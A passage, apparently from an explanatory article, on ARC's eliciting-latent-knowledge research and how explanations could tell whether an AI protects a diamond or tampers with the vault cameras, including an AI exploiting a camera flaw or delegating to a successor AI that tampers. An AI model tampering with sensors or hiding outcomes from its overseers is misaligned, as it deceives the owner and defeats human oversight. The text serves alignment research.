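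Christiano grants that a problem of allocating effort remains, because someone has to decide which facts about the environment to learn. ARC would like to learn roughly the same facts as the AI, so Christiano proposes learning everything about the environment that is needed to predict the AI's loss. Since the AI learned by lowering that loss, this should include at least everything it could have learned.

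This would mostly solve the problem of the apples and the Moon. If two separate facts are enough to predict the loss, nobody has to derive them from gravity. A preference for simpler facts might still favor gravity, but training was similarly biased toward simplicity and the model didn't learn gravity.

The argument is weaker for what a model learns after training. If a model finds a web page that describes a flaw in the vault's cameras, it can use the flaw immediately, even though knowing about it never affected the training loss. ARC could still hope to explain how the model would respond to such a page, since that is a computation. But to estimate the danger, ARC would also need to know how likely the model is to find one, and the training data may contain little evidence about that.

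### Explanations that appeal to someone's goals

People often explain a result by saying that an agent was trying to achieve it. These explanations are called teleological. For example, Matolcsi expects to find food in a store in the morning because the store has fairly competent employees whose job is to stock the shelves. Matolcsi doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. In a world full of agents, it is hard to explain much concisely without teleological explanations.

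Taking facts about the world as given is dangerous in the diamond vault example. "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains why the cameras show a diamond, but it is equally true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. An explanation must be able to assume that a guard will turn up for work, but it can't be allowed to rest solely on the assumption that the AI will get what it wants. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would distinguish between these assumptions.

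Christiano's boundary suggests that an explanation can't take the AI's goals as given. The AI is a computation, so the explanation has to derive the AI's actions from its weights. Guards and store employees are part of the environment, so the explanation can use learned facts about what they usually do.

This doesn't help if the AI hires people to protect the diamond or builds another AI to do it. The explanation might then say that the new AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond, which again fits both protection and tampering. (The fragility proposal has the same difficulty.)

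Christiano agrees that this is a problem and doesn't offer a solution. People will be uncertain whether the new AI is aligned, and so will the AI that built it. ARC can't guarantee that an aligned AI will succeed at aligning the systems it builds, or at anything else. It hopes to help AIs that do AI research the same way it helps human researchers, by developing good alignment methods for them to use. Christiano describes the program as a way to align AI systems in the current paradigm, and doesn't promise that it will work for all future systems.

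This is consistent with ARC's original request, which was only that a reporter say what the model knows. If the first AI expects its successor to tamper with the cameras, that expectation is part of its computation, and a good explanation should reveal it. If the first AI doesn't know what its successor will do, an honest reporter would say that the diamond may not be safe, and the owner could reject the plan.

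But a search for plans that make the cameras show a diamond might favor delegating the work to whoever gets that result most reliably, without the AI learning how they do it. If the owner rejected all such plans, they would lose much of the benefit of an AI that can delegate. Otherwise, they would need another way to find out whether the new AI could be trusted.
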